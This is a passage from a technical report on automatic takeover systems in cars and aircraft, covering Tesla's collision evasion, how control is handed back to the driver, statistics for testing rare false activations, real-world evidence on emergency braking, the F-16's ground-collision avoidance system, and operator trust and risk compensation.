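The regulation avoids most of the dispute over who should prevail, because a driver who is stationary a metre from a wall almost never has a good reason to press the accelerator fully. If he does have one, the intervention delays him by only a few seconds. This caution also means that the rule covers car parks and shopfronts but not Ikebukuro, where the car was moving at about 96 km/h, or Katy. At those speeds full acceleration is more often deliberate, for overtaking or joining a motorway, and a car that wrongly refuses it could leave the driver in the path of a lorry.

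Toyota has instead tried to judge the driver's intent from context. Since 2020 it has offered a system in Japan that restrains sudden hard acceleration even when nothing is in front of the car. The system does not intervene if, for example, the driver has switched on an indicator and is probably about to overtake.

### Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion

In September 2026 Tesla began releasing Automatic Collision Evasion, a feature that takes control from a person driving by hand, steers around a hazard, and then keeps driving. Of the systems in this report that are available to private drivers, it is the closest to Toyota's original idea of a Guardian.

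Tesla's announcement of 4 September, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*, names three situations in which Full Self-Driving may take over from the driver. It can activate "when an imminent collision is detected" and automatic emergency braking may not be enough. It may also engage if the car detects that the driver is heavily distracted or has switched Full Self-Driving off by accident. The release notes of 9 September, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), give reaching toward the back seat as an example of distraction.

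Tesla's wording requires an imminent collision only for the first trigger, so the other two let the car take over from a driver even if the road ahead is clear.

The operating limits are narrower than the triggers. The car must be on a divided road, below 85 mph, with its steering working and no pedestrians or cyclists nearby, according to a trade press article, Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla*. Tesla's release notes do not mention these limits. They refer drivers to the owner's manual, but the collision-avoidance chapter of the Model S manual, in the edition on Tesla's Chinese site, does not cover the feature. The limits make sense as a way to contain mistakes, since a needless swerve on a divided road cannot meet oncoming traffic. They would also have prevented the feature from operating on the two-lane street in Katy.

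Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) relays an account of the controls from the news site Not a Tesla App. That account differs considerably from the manual's rules for emergency braking in Tesla cars.

| Driver's action | During emergency braking | During Automatic Collision Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Steers sharply | Braking stops | Evasion stops, if the driver uses real force |
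| Presses the accelerator hard | Braking stops | No effect |
| Uses the brake | Braking stops after a press and release | Car slows more, but the evasion continues |

Ignoring the accelerator guards against a driver pressing the wrong pedal, and adding the driver's braking to the car's is sensible in most emergencies. It is less clear how the car should respond to the driver's steering. A driver startled by a wheel that moves by itself may well grip it and pull the other way, which is also how a driver cancels the manoeuvre. In the earlier example, the car that moves 2 metres sideways to pass a lorry is travelling sideways at about 3.5 m/s halfway through. If the driver cancels then and does nothing more, the car crosses a whole lane in the next second. The car would therefore do better to finish straightening up before it returns control.

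Electrek reported that Tesla had not said whether owners can turn the feature off. The release notes mention a setting that disables Full Self-Driving, but not whether it also disables the evasion. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, wrote that he would welcome the car intervening after an accidental disengagement but did not want it to take the steering when he had chosen to drive. He had grounds to worry about false activations, because Electrek had documented the same generation of software swerving towards a ditch for no reason. Gear Live points out that Tesla has not published how often the feature acts wrongly.

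The trigger for accidental disengagement addresses the danger that a driver will nudge the wheel, switch off the automation without noticing, and leave nobody steering. But many drivers take the wheel because the software is doing something wrong. If the car mistakes such a correction for an accident, it gives control back to the software the driver has just overruled. MCAS repeatedly resumed control after pilots had overruled it. A Tesla driver can at least stop the feature by steering, but any feature of this kind ought to treat a second refusal as final.

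Tesla's notes state that the feature tries to keep the vehicle safe "and then continue driving". They don't explain why, but the triggers suggest reasons. A parent who has turned towards the back seat cannot take control the moment the swerve ends. A driver who switched the automation off by accident believes it is still on and expects the car to keep driving.

The same behaviour is harder to defend when an alert driver met a sudden obstacle, because he was driving a second ago and may think he still is. Distraction raises another problem, because Full Self-Driving requires constant human supervision and the car leaves that job to someone it has just classified as unfit to watch the road. The car can reasonably keep driving for the few seconds it takes to get the driver's attention, but it should then return control or stop.

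### Giving control back

Auto GCAS can return control immediately because its pilots are usually competent people who made one mistake, but a system that has taken over from a sleeping or ill operator needs evidence that the person can now operate the vehicle or machine before returning control.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that need no supervision, offers a model. The car may count the driver as available only if at least two separate signs, such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. Overriding the system must also take less steering force when the driver is attentive, for example looking at the road rather than at a phone. If the driver's input is about to cause a collision, the car may weaken or ignore it.

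A person who has just woken may not be ready to take control. In January 2011 the first officer of an Air Canada Boeing 767 woke from a nap over the Atlantic. He first mistook Venus for another aircraft, then saw a real one approaching 1,000 feet below and believed it was on a collision course. He pushed the nose down, the captain pulled it back up, and 16 people were injured. Canadian investigators pointed to sleep inertia, the confusion that follows waking. A camera would have shown his eyes open and directed outside, and his control input was strong and deliberate, so neither would have revealed his confusion. For a driver who has been asleep, ending the journey is safer than relying on any alertness test the car could give at speed.

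Even drivers who have been awake throughout need time to take back control. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked people in a simulator to take the wheel back with no emergency, they took about 2 to 26 seconds. Even after taking the wheel, drivers need time to steer steadily. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that this took 35 to 40 seconds after a period of automated driving. At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels more than a kilometre in that time. A system that has taken over for longer than a brief correction should therefore choose a straight, quiet stretch of road for the hand-back and keep its emergency functions ready for the following minute.

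Many systems return control just after their sensor data becomes unreliable, which is the worst time to do it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot and the stall protection both relied on the missing data, so both shut off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable instruments. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crash killed all 228 people on board. A machine that loses a sensor should, where it can, hold a simple safe course for a while (level flight at a fixed thrust, or staying in lane while slowing down) and alert the operator to what has failed before returning control.

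Finally, the operator and the machine need to agree on who is in control. Pilots who share a cockpit do this aloud. One announces that the other has the controls, the other confirms it, and the first repeats it. The 1998 version of Auto GCAS provided only the first step, a call of "You got it!", which is enough for a pilot whose hand is already on the stick. A car could complete the exchange by announcing that it is ready to return control, waiting for an action that nobody performs by accident, such as pressing two buttons on the wheel at once, and then confirming with a sound and a change in the display that the driver has control. Fading out the car's share of the steering makes the transfer smoother, but for those few seconds neither party is fully steering, so the display should not show that the driver is in control until the fade has finished. If the driver doesn't complete the exchange,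 the car keeps control and looks for somewhere to stop.

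## Testing the system and measuring its benefit

How strict an override rule should be depends on how often the system is wrong, and engineers have to estimate that before the system has taken control from any customer. They work in stages, starting with a design on paper and ending with crash records from millions of cars.

### From paper to public roads

In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the system could cause harm, such as braking for a shadow or failing to brake for a stopped lorry, and judge how severe and how likely each one is. Their judgements depend on how they assume people will respond. In its analysis of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault. US accident investigators found that Boeing had checked this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that caused the movement. In the real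 failures, the faulty sensor set off several alarms at the same time.

Simulation lets engineers run the software through millions of situations, including crashes they could never stage. It is good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often they will occur, because simulated pedestrians do only what a programmer thought of. Tests on a closed track add real brakes, tyres and sensors. A few hundred runs can establish that a car stops for a dummy at 80 km/h, but not that it will go the next ten years without braking for a shadow.

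In silent running, the software runs in ordinary cars while people drive, and it records when it would have intervened. If it would have braked hard for an overhead sign that the driver passed safely under, engineers have found a false activation without anyone getting hurt. But they cannot find out how the driver would have reacted to the braking, or whether the car behind would have stopped. The absence of false activations can also be misleading, because a system with a mud-covered camera would produce none. Engineers therefore also have to check whether the software would have intervened before real crashes and near misses.

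In a limited release, the system is allowed to take control in a small number of cars or only in narrow conditions, such as on divided roads. The last stage is to compare crash rates. This is the only stage that measures the benefit directly, but it takes years, and any harm the system causes will already have happened by then.

### The statistics of rare errors

Suppose a test fleet has driven 3 million km in silent running without a false activation. If the true rate is r per million km, the probability of a clean record over n million km is

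P = e^(−rn)

If a system wrongly activates once per million km on average, the chance that it covers 3 million km without a false activation is e^(−3), or 5 per cent. At a higher rate, the chance is smaller. After 3 million km without a false activation, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one per million km. For any other distance without a false activation, they divide 3 by the distance driven to get the upper limit on the rate. If one false activation occurs, they need about 4.7 million km to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per million km.

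Systems that meet the limit can often fail this test. A system whose true error rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of driving 3 million km without an error, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74 per cent chance. To pass reliably, a company needs either a much better system than the claim requires or a much longer test.

At one false activation per million km, a person who drives 15,000 km a year would experience one every 67 years, but ten million such drivers would experience 150,000 a year between them. To support a claim of one per billion km, the cars would have to drive 3 billion km without a false activation. That would take a hundred test cars about 400 years at 200 km a day each, but a million customers' cars could do it in 75 days at 40 km a day each, which is why silent running in cars already on the road is so attractive.

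The calculation assumes that the test kilometres resemble the ones customers will drive. False activations tend to cluster around particular causes, such as a steel bridge or low winter sun, so 3 million km driven in California in summer is weak evidence about the false activation rate in Norway in January.

Missed activations are harder to count because dangerous situations are rare. According to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator pool their data, the United States had an estimated 6.2 million police-reported crashes in 2024. That is roughly one crash for every 850,000 km driven, so 3 million km would include three or four crashes, perhaps one of them a rear-end collision. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system catches at least 99 per cent of hazards, engineers need to test it on about 300 hazards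 without a miss. Most of those hazards have to come from simulation and track tests.

### Why an update partly resets the evidence

The 3 million km are evidence about the version of the software that drove them. Changing a few lines in a fixed rule may affect only one situation, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault engineers were fixing.

In October 2021, an update to a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving introduced a communication fault between two computer chips, and some cars gave false collision warnings or braked without cause. Tesla withdrew the update and recalled nearly 12,000 cars. Because only a limited group of drivers had the update, the fault reached far fewer people than it might have.

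Engineers can recover some of the old evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the new version. If the new version also makes no false activation over the same 3 million km, the same limit on the error rate applies, provided nobody adjusted the software to fit those recordings. Fixing a fault found in a recording and then testing on that recording proves little, so a careful company reserves some recordings for testing only. Replay works less well if the update comes with a new camera, or if the new version would have steered the car off the recorded path.

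Frequent updates limit the evidence available for each version. If the fleet of 100 cars gets a new version every month, it drives only 600,000 km on each one. By itself, a month without false activations supports an upper limit of five per million km.

### Automatic emergency braking in real crashes

The strongest field evidence concerns automatic emergency braking. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (PARTS, 2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers, covering 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, matched these records with police reports from 16 states.

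The analysts did not know how far each car had driven, so they compared two kinds of crash. Emergency braking should reduce how often a car hits the vehicle ahead. It should have little effect on how often another vehicle hits the car from behind, so those crashes indicate how much the cars were exposed to traffic.

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
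| Without | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58 per cent lower for the equipped cars. Some of that difference arises because equipped cars are newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. After adjusting for model year, driver age, weather and other factors, PARTS estimated that emergency braking reduced these crashes by 49 per cent. The figure rose from 46 per cent for the oldest models to 52 per cent for the newest.

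The table below adds results on injuries from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) and Swedish results from Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (2025). The Swedish study used the same kind of comparison on 2,160 collisions with pedestrians and 3,374 with cyclists.

| Crash type | Reduction | 95% range |
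|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead, US | 49% | 48 to 50% |
| Same, moderate or worse injury | 55% | 54 to 57% |
| Same, fatal or serious injury | 42% | 36 to 47% |
| Hitting pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, US | 9% | 3 to 14% |
| Hitting pedestrians, Sweden | 20% | 10 to 30% |
| Hitting cyclists, Sweden | 20% | 10 to 31% |
| Hitting pedestrians in darkness, Sweden | 17% | −1 to 35% |
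| Hitting cyclists in darkness, Sweden | 20% | −5 to 45% |

Emergency braking clearly works well when a car is about to hit the back of another car, but much less well when it is about to hit people outside a car. The Swedish results are consistent with either a useful benefit in darkness or none. David Harkey, president of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute's research had found that pedestrian braking systems performed poorly in the dark.

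The US study found a smaller benefit in darkness and bad weather, on curves, for older drivers and for full-size pickups. Emergency braking was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry. In its 2026 report, PARTS found that equipped cars made up an unusually large share of the cars in rear-end crashes on wintry surfaces. This finding is a reason to investigate wintry surfaces, but it does not measure how well the braking worked on them.

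The evidence on speed looks contradictory. PARTS found a smaller benefit on roads with lower speed limits, but it also found a smaller reduction for the worst injuries, which it attributed partly to speeds higher than the systems were designed for. A speed limit is a poor guide to how fast a car was going when it needed to brake, and police reports contain little information about actual speeds.

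These figures do not isolate the effect of the takeover. Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so the 49 per cent includes crashes that drivers avoided by responding to the warning. The analysts also could not tell whether a driver had switched the system off, so the braking may work better when it is on than the figure suggests. Lane warnings alone had no clear effect on crashes in which cars ran off the road (2 per cent), while warnings combined with steering assistance reduced these crashes by 5 per cent. This suggests that intervening may help, but the ranges for the two estimates overlap, so the advantage of steering assistance is uncertain.

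Amin and colleagues also found in the Swedish data that when a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, the injuries were about as severe with emergency braking as without it. If the systems often braked late, one would expect slower impacts and milder injuries. The researchers suggest that the cars either avoided the collision entirely or did not brake at all. Earlier predictions that such systems would cut pedestrian deaths by more than 80 per cent now look very optimistic. The researchers say one possible reason is that manufacturers make the systems cautious to avoid false activations.

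The German insurers' study *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (UDV, 2026) compared accidents in which no car had emergency braking with accidents in which every car had it. Collisions with a moving or waiting vehicle ahead made up a quarter of the 2,562 accidents without emergency braking, but only 12.5 per cent of the 160 with it. If emergency braking affected no other kind of accident, this would imply that it reduced these collisions by about 57 per cent, in line with the American result. But the 12.5 per cent represents only 20 accidents, and on a rough calculation the true reduction could be anywhere from 30 to 73 per cent.

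### How much false braking is there?

Nobody has a comparable figure for false activations, because unnecessary braking usually doesn't lead to a police report, so regulators rely largely on complaints. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of emergency braking with nothing in the way. Six alleged collisions with minor injuries. The same month NHTSA opened another investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints, mainly of sudden braking while driver assistance was on.

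That is one complaint for every 6,100 Hondas and one for every 1,200 Teslas. Complaints can show that a fault exists but not how common it is, because most drivers who experience false braking never report it. These complaints also covered different features and periods, so the two rates can't be used to compare how often the cars braked falsely.

Crash records can indirectly show whether false braking is causing many collisions, because vehicles with emergency braking should then be hit from behind more often. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this with mileage records from 8.6 million vehicles and found that vehicles with emergency braking were hit from behind as often as other vehicles or less often. The result supports the comparison in the larger study, which would have exaggerated the benefit if emergency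 braking had increased these crashes. It also makes it unlikely that false braking is causing many unnoticed collisions, although the data covered only small SUVs and pickups and would not reveal a fault confined to one model.

The acceptable rate of false activations depends on how many crashes the system prevents and how much worse a crash is than a false activation. About three in ten US crashes are rear-end collisions, which is roughly one for every 3 million km driven. If emergency braking prevents half of them, it prevents one crash for every 6 million km. If we again assume that a crash is 50 times as bad as a needless burst of braking, the system is worth having as long as it makes fewer than 50 false activations in 6 million km, or about one every 120,000 km. At one per million km, it would be well worth having. This calculation leaves out drivers who switch the system off in annoyance,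 so a manufacturer should aim well below the break-even rate.

### The US braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, sets pass-or-fail tests for some of these questions. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness.

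The test vehicle ahead may be stationary, moving slowly or braking. If it is stationary, the car must stop from speeds of up to 50 mph without the driver's help. In the faster tests, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough.

These requirements push manufacturers to make their systems intervene earlier. At 50 mph (22 m/s), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 31 metres to stop, and it travels about 7 more during the system's delay. A driver who plans to swerve 2 metres around the obstacle, at the sideways acceleration assumed earlier, needs only 26 metres. To meet the requirements, a car must therefore start braking about half a second before that driver has to act. This gives some support to the prediction by John Bozzella, who heads the carmakers' trade association, that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA, however, estimated that the standard would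 save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

Two tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate that strongly reflects radar, like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking in either test. Passing shows that the manufacturer has dealt with two well-known causes of false braking, but it gives almost no information about how often the car will brake falsely for other reasons. Measuring that requires long driving on real roads.

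The compliance date for major manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and small manufacturers' date from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days to comment before the agency can make a final decision, although NHTSA headlined its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, as if the change were settled. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

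Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of emergency braking and the industry had more than five years to prepare. A car can have emergency braking and still fail the tests, so the 90 per cent figure does not refute NHTSA's point. But a delay also removes pressure to fix the weaknesses that the field studies found, especially with pedestrians at night. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and its dangers, which would be valuable whatever compliance date it chooses.

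### The save record of Auto GCAS

The F-16's ground-avoidance system nearly failed to reach service because the accident data used to assess it left out the number of hours flown. According to Shapiro, the Air Force had halted the programme on the basis of these data. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, noticed the omission when he reviewed the data in 2003. Nobody could calculate accident rates without the hours, so he added them and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all. His work helped persuade the Air Force to install the system.

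In a test campaign of 103 flights that ended in autumn 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. By the calculation used for false activations, the true failure rate was probably below one in 560. But test pilots set up the recoveries deliberately, about 16 to a flight, in jets whose sensors were presumably working, so they were not a random sample of emergencies.

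AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gave an earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The number of pilots saved already exceeds the Air Force's forecast of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service life.

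A recovery counts as a save only if the jet would otherwise have crashed, and establishing that takes some investigation. When an unconscious student's F-16 pulled up in 2016, his instructor could not tell whether the system had acted or the student had woken in time. The recording from the head-up display showed which had happened. Saves are harder to confirm when the pilot was conscious, because he might have pulled up by himself a moment later.

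The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions, but eleven saves are too few to establish that. Even if no equipped jet had hit the ground in that time, eleven successes in eleven emergencies would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the system works in more than 76 per cent of cases. A proper estimate needs the number of crashes the system failed to prevent, which is not on the laboratory's page.

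Historical losses provide a check on the number of saves. Wetsig reports that ground collisions caused about half of F-16 losses and mid-air collisions about 24 per cent, and that the Air Force had lost about one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions. This implies that it lost about two a year to ground collisions. The ten saves between September 2014 and July 2020 come to 1.7 a year, about what one would expect from a system that prevents most ground collisions. The comparison is rough, because the size of the fleet changed and not every F-16 had the system.

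### Recognising failed sensors

A takeover system can pass every test run with working sensors and still fail when sunlight blinds its camera. The software detects no vehicle and carries on, just as it would on an empty road. To avoid this, the system needs a separate check on how well its sensors are working.

Since 2021 Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software meant to detect when glare, dust or fog degrades their view. NHTSA has been investigating whether that software works. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in cars using Full Self-Driving. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Full Self-Driving also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

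In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of about 2.4 million cars to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect. Tesla began developing an improved check in June 2024, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know which cars had received the update. Limits in how Tesla labelled its data may have hidden crashes beyond these nine.

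A useful check would compare the car's detection range with the range it needs. At 30 m/s on a dry road, a car needs 65 metres to detect an obstacle and stop. If fog cuts its detection range to 50 metres, it can stop in time only below about 26 m/s, so a car that is driving itself should slow down at once. A driver who has to take over at 30 m/s needs 101 metres, so the warning should come while the detection range is still longer than that. The car could estimate its range from the most distant lane markings it can recognise, or detect that the range has fallen when vehicles disappear from its image while still close. A second kind of sensor, such as radar, would provide an independent comparison.

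If a guardian system loses visibility while a person is driving, it should warn the driver that its protection is unavailable. Engineers can test this by adding glare and fog to recorded images and measuring how soon the warning appears. NHTSA's November proposal includes a related test of whether an emergency braking system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver.

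## Trust, reliance and changes in the operator's behaviour

Tests measure how well a takeover system works when it is on and the operator behaves as usual. In service, some operators switch the system off, and others may take more risks because they expect it to save them.

### Calibrated trust

An operator's trust is *calibrated* when they rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. Operators with too little trust switch off a system that would help them, and those with too much rely on it in situations it can't handle. The right amount of trust can vary within a single journey. Because emergency braking works much better for vehicles than for pedestrians, a driver whose car has braked well for a van should not expect it to brake as well for a pedestrian.

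Operators find it hard to calibrate their trust in guardian systems because these systems rarely act. Suppose that emergency braking prevents one crash every 6 million km, as estimated earlier, and brakes falsely once every million km. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year for 50 years covers 750,000 km. Over that distance, the system has about a 12 per cent chance of preventing a crash and about a 53 per cent chance of braking falsely at least once. About 42 per cent of drivers would experience neither. Another 47 per cent would experience only false activations, so all their direct evidence would count against a system that is well worth having.

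When the system brakes in a near miss on a real road, drivers often can't tell whether they would have stopped in time by themselves. Most of what they believe about the system therefore has to come from other sources, such as other people's stories.

### What F-16 pilots thought of Auto GCAS

The best field evidence on trust in a takeover system comes from Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, and their colleagues. They first studied 15 test pilots who had flown Auto GCAS before the Air Force put it into service. They found that avoiding false alarms did the most to win these pilots' trust. The system's reliability in tests and its familiar recovery manoeuvre also helped. Most of the pilots liked being able to anticipate a takeover from two chevrons on the head-up display, which move towards each other and meet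 as the system takes control.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues describe the same group in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Eleven of the pilots plotted their trust against the system's capability, on a graph where a diagonal line marked a perfect match. Their plots tended to start below the line and end just under it. The pilots judged the capability themselves, so the graph shows that their trust matched their opinion of the system, which may have differed from its real performance. They had also helped to develop the system, which may have made them view it more favourably.

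The next study, from 2015 to 2018, covered pilots in ordinary squadrons. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results:

| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high |

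In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Some units flew with it switched off. Technical information about what caused the errors helped. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that pilots came to trust the system partly because they attributed faults to hardware problems. That makes sense, because mechanics can replace a faulty part, whereas an unexplained pull-up might happen again at any time.

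Stories of saves had a large effect on pilots' trust. Lyons describes the rescue of the unconscious student in 2016 as the tipping point, because there was a video of it, published that September (Jackman, 2016, *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*). Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation, so their trust must have come largely from such stories and from training.

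Koltai and colleagues heard false rumours that Auto GCAS didn't work, although none of the jets that had crashed carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had flown with a different system. Others said Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but did not mention any benefit to themselves.

In the second year, pilots became more concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation, yet their trust in the system rose. By the third year, a fix was on its way, and pilots understood the problem and could predict when it would occur. This suggests that nuisance activations damage trust less when operators know the cause.

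The study can't separate these influences, because the stories, training and software all changed over the same period. The number of survey responses also fell by almost half, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less likely to reply. Very high trust isn't necessarily calibrated trust either, since stories of saves leave out the failures.

### How often drivers switch systems off

In a January 2025 survey of 1,561 car owners by the British consumer organisation Which?, 54 per cent switched off at least one of five main assistance features at least some of the time. The figure was 42 per cent for lane-keeping, 34 per cent for emergency braking and 32 per cent for attention or drowsiness monitoring. Half of those who switched off lane-keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting. A 75-year-old driver said she was terrified when the steering wheel suddenly spun as she passed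 parked cars.

A newer British survey for the dealership group Dick Lovett, reported by Carscoops, found that 21.3 per cent disabled emergency braking and nearly 18 per cent avoided lane-keeping. Many complained that the systems were too aggressive. In Australia, one in five drivers with such features had switched at least one off, according to the University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives*.

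Observations of parked cars are more encouraging. In *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute, reports checking nearly 2,400 cars at dealerships around Washington, D.C. Front crash prevention (a collision warning or emergency braking) was on in 96 per cent. Some kind of lane system was on in 87 per cent, up from 51 per cent eight years earlier. But among cars that could steer back into the lane, only 76 per cent had that function on, and another 11 per cent had only the warning on.

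The British and American figures are compatible, because a driver who switches emergency braking off once a month counts in the Which? survey but would probably have it on when a researcher looked. In many American cars the driver can't disable it. How much protection people lose depends on how often they switch it off. If the 34 per cent in the Which? survey did so for every journey, about a third of the benefit would be lost, but if they did so on one journey in ten, the loss would be about 3 per cent.

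Drivers who switch off one annoying function can also lose the protection of another. In many cars, drivers can't switch off routine lane-keeping without losing the emergency version too (Passingham, *Is technology ruining new cars?*). Speed-limit warnings are a common irritant. In tests by Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, the worst car displayed a wrong limit at about one in four places where the limit changed, and the best at about one in ten (Doyle, 2026, *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them*).

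Distrust of one system doesn't always spread to others. Lyons and colleagues had fighter pilots work with several drones and found that one unreliable drone did not reduce the pilots' trust in the rest, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Drivers might therefore keep emergency braking on even if the speed warnings are unreliable, provided each has its own switch.

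### Does protection lead to risk-taking?

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure has made the activity safer. The classic example is a 1980s study of Munich taxis by Aschenbrenner, Biehl and colleagues. It compared taxis with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer, to otherwise similar taxis without them. Over three years, both groups had about the same accident rate. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

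The taxi drivers had a reason to exploit better brakes, because a faster trip earns more money. Other drivers seem to have compensated less. In 2009 the US road safety regulator estimated that anti-lock brakes had reduced cars' overall crash involvement by 6 per cent, although they had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. By contrast, American studies found that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by about half.

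Field results for emergency braking are also evidence against full compensation. The 49 per cent reduction in collisions with the vehicle ahead was measured among ordinary drivers, many of whom presumably knew that their cars had the system, so it already reflects any extra risks they took. Drivers would have to get into twice as many dangerous situations to cancel the benefit of a system that prevents half of all crashes, but only 10 per cent more if the system prevents 9 per cent, the American figure for pedestrians and cyclists. Compensation is therefore a greater concern where the system prevents fewer crashes. A driver who watches the road less because the car brakes well for other cars will also be slower to notice pedestrians.

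The pilots gave some direct evidence of changed behaviour. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto GCAS would change how people fly, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower with it. Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default, partly because a pilot could use them to judge how close to the ground he could go. According to Lyons, by the third year of the later study pilots were using the chevrons when strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). This might be risky if they pulled up later than before, or prudent if they pulled up earlier.

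People change their behaviour more clearly when the machine does the routine work. In a small field study by Reagan and colleagues (2021), drivers used a Volvo system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that transport specialists consider misuse of assistance and distraction by in-car features greater dangers than mechanical problems. This is expert opinion, not crash data, but it fits the Volvo result. A guardian system gives drivers less opportunity to disengage, because they soon notice if they stop steering.

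### Attention and skill

Reduced attention and lost skill can look the same in an emergency but need different remedies. A driver who has started to glance at a phone can put it away and drive as well as before, but one who has lost a skill will perform badly even with full attention and needs practice. Researchers can tell which problem an operator has by switching the system off, telling the operator, and measuring performance again, since an immediate recovery shows that the problem was attention.

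Casner and colleagues (2014) tested the skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The researchers concluded that how well pilots keep these mental skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is on. Pilots who are inattentive for long periods may therefore lose these skills.

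Drivers with a guardian system practise ordinary driving every day. The system replaces them only in emergencies, which most have had little practice in handling, so they have little emergency skill to lose. The risk of losing skill is greater when a display replaces the operator's own judgement. A pilot who always times his pull-up by the chevrons may become worse at timing it without them. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to find out whether pilots with chevrons fly lower. The same experiment could test for lost skill if the researchers then removed the chevrons.

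### Design choices that help

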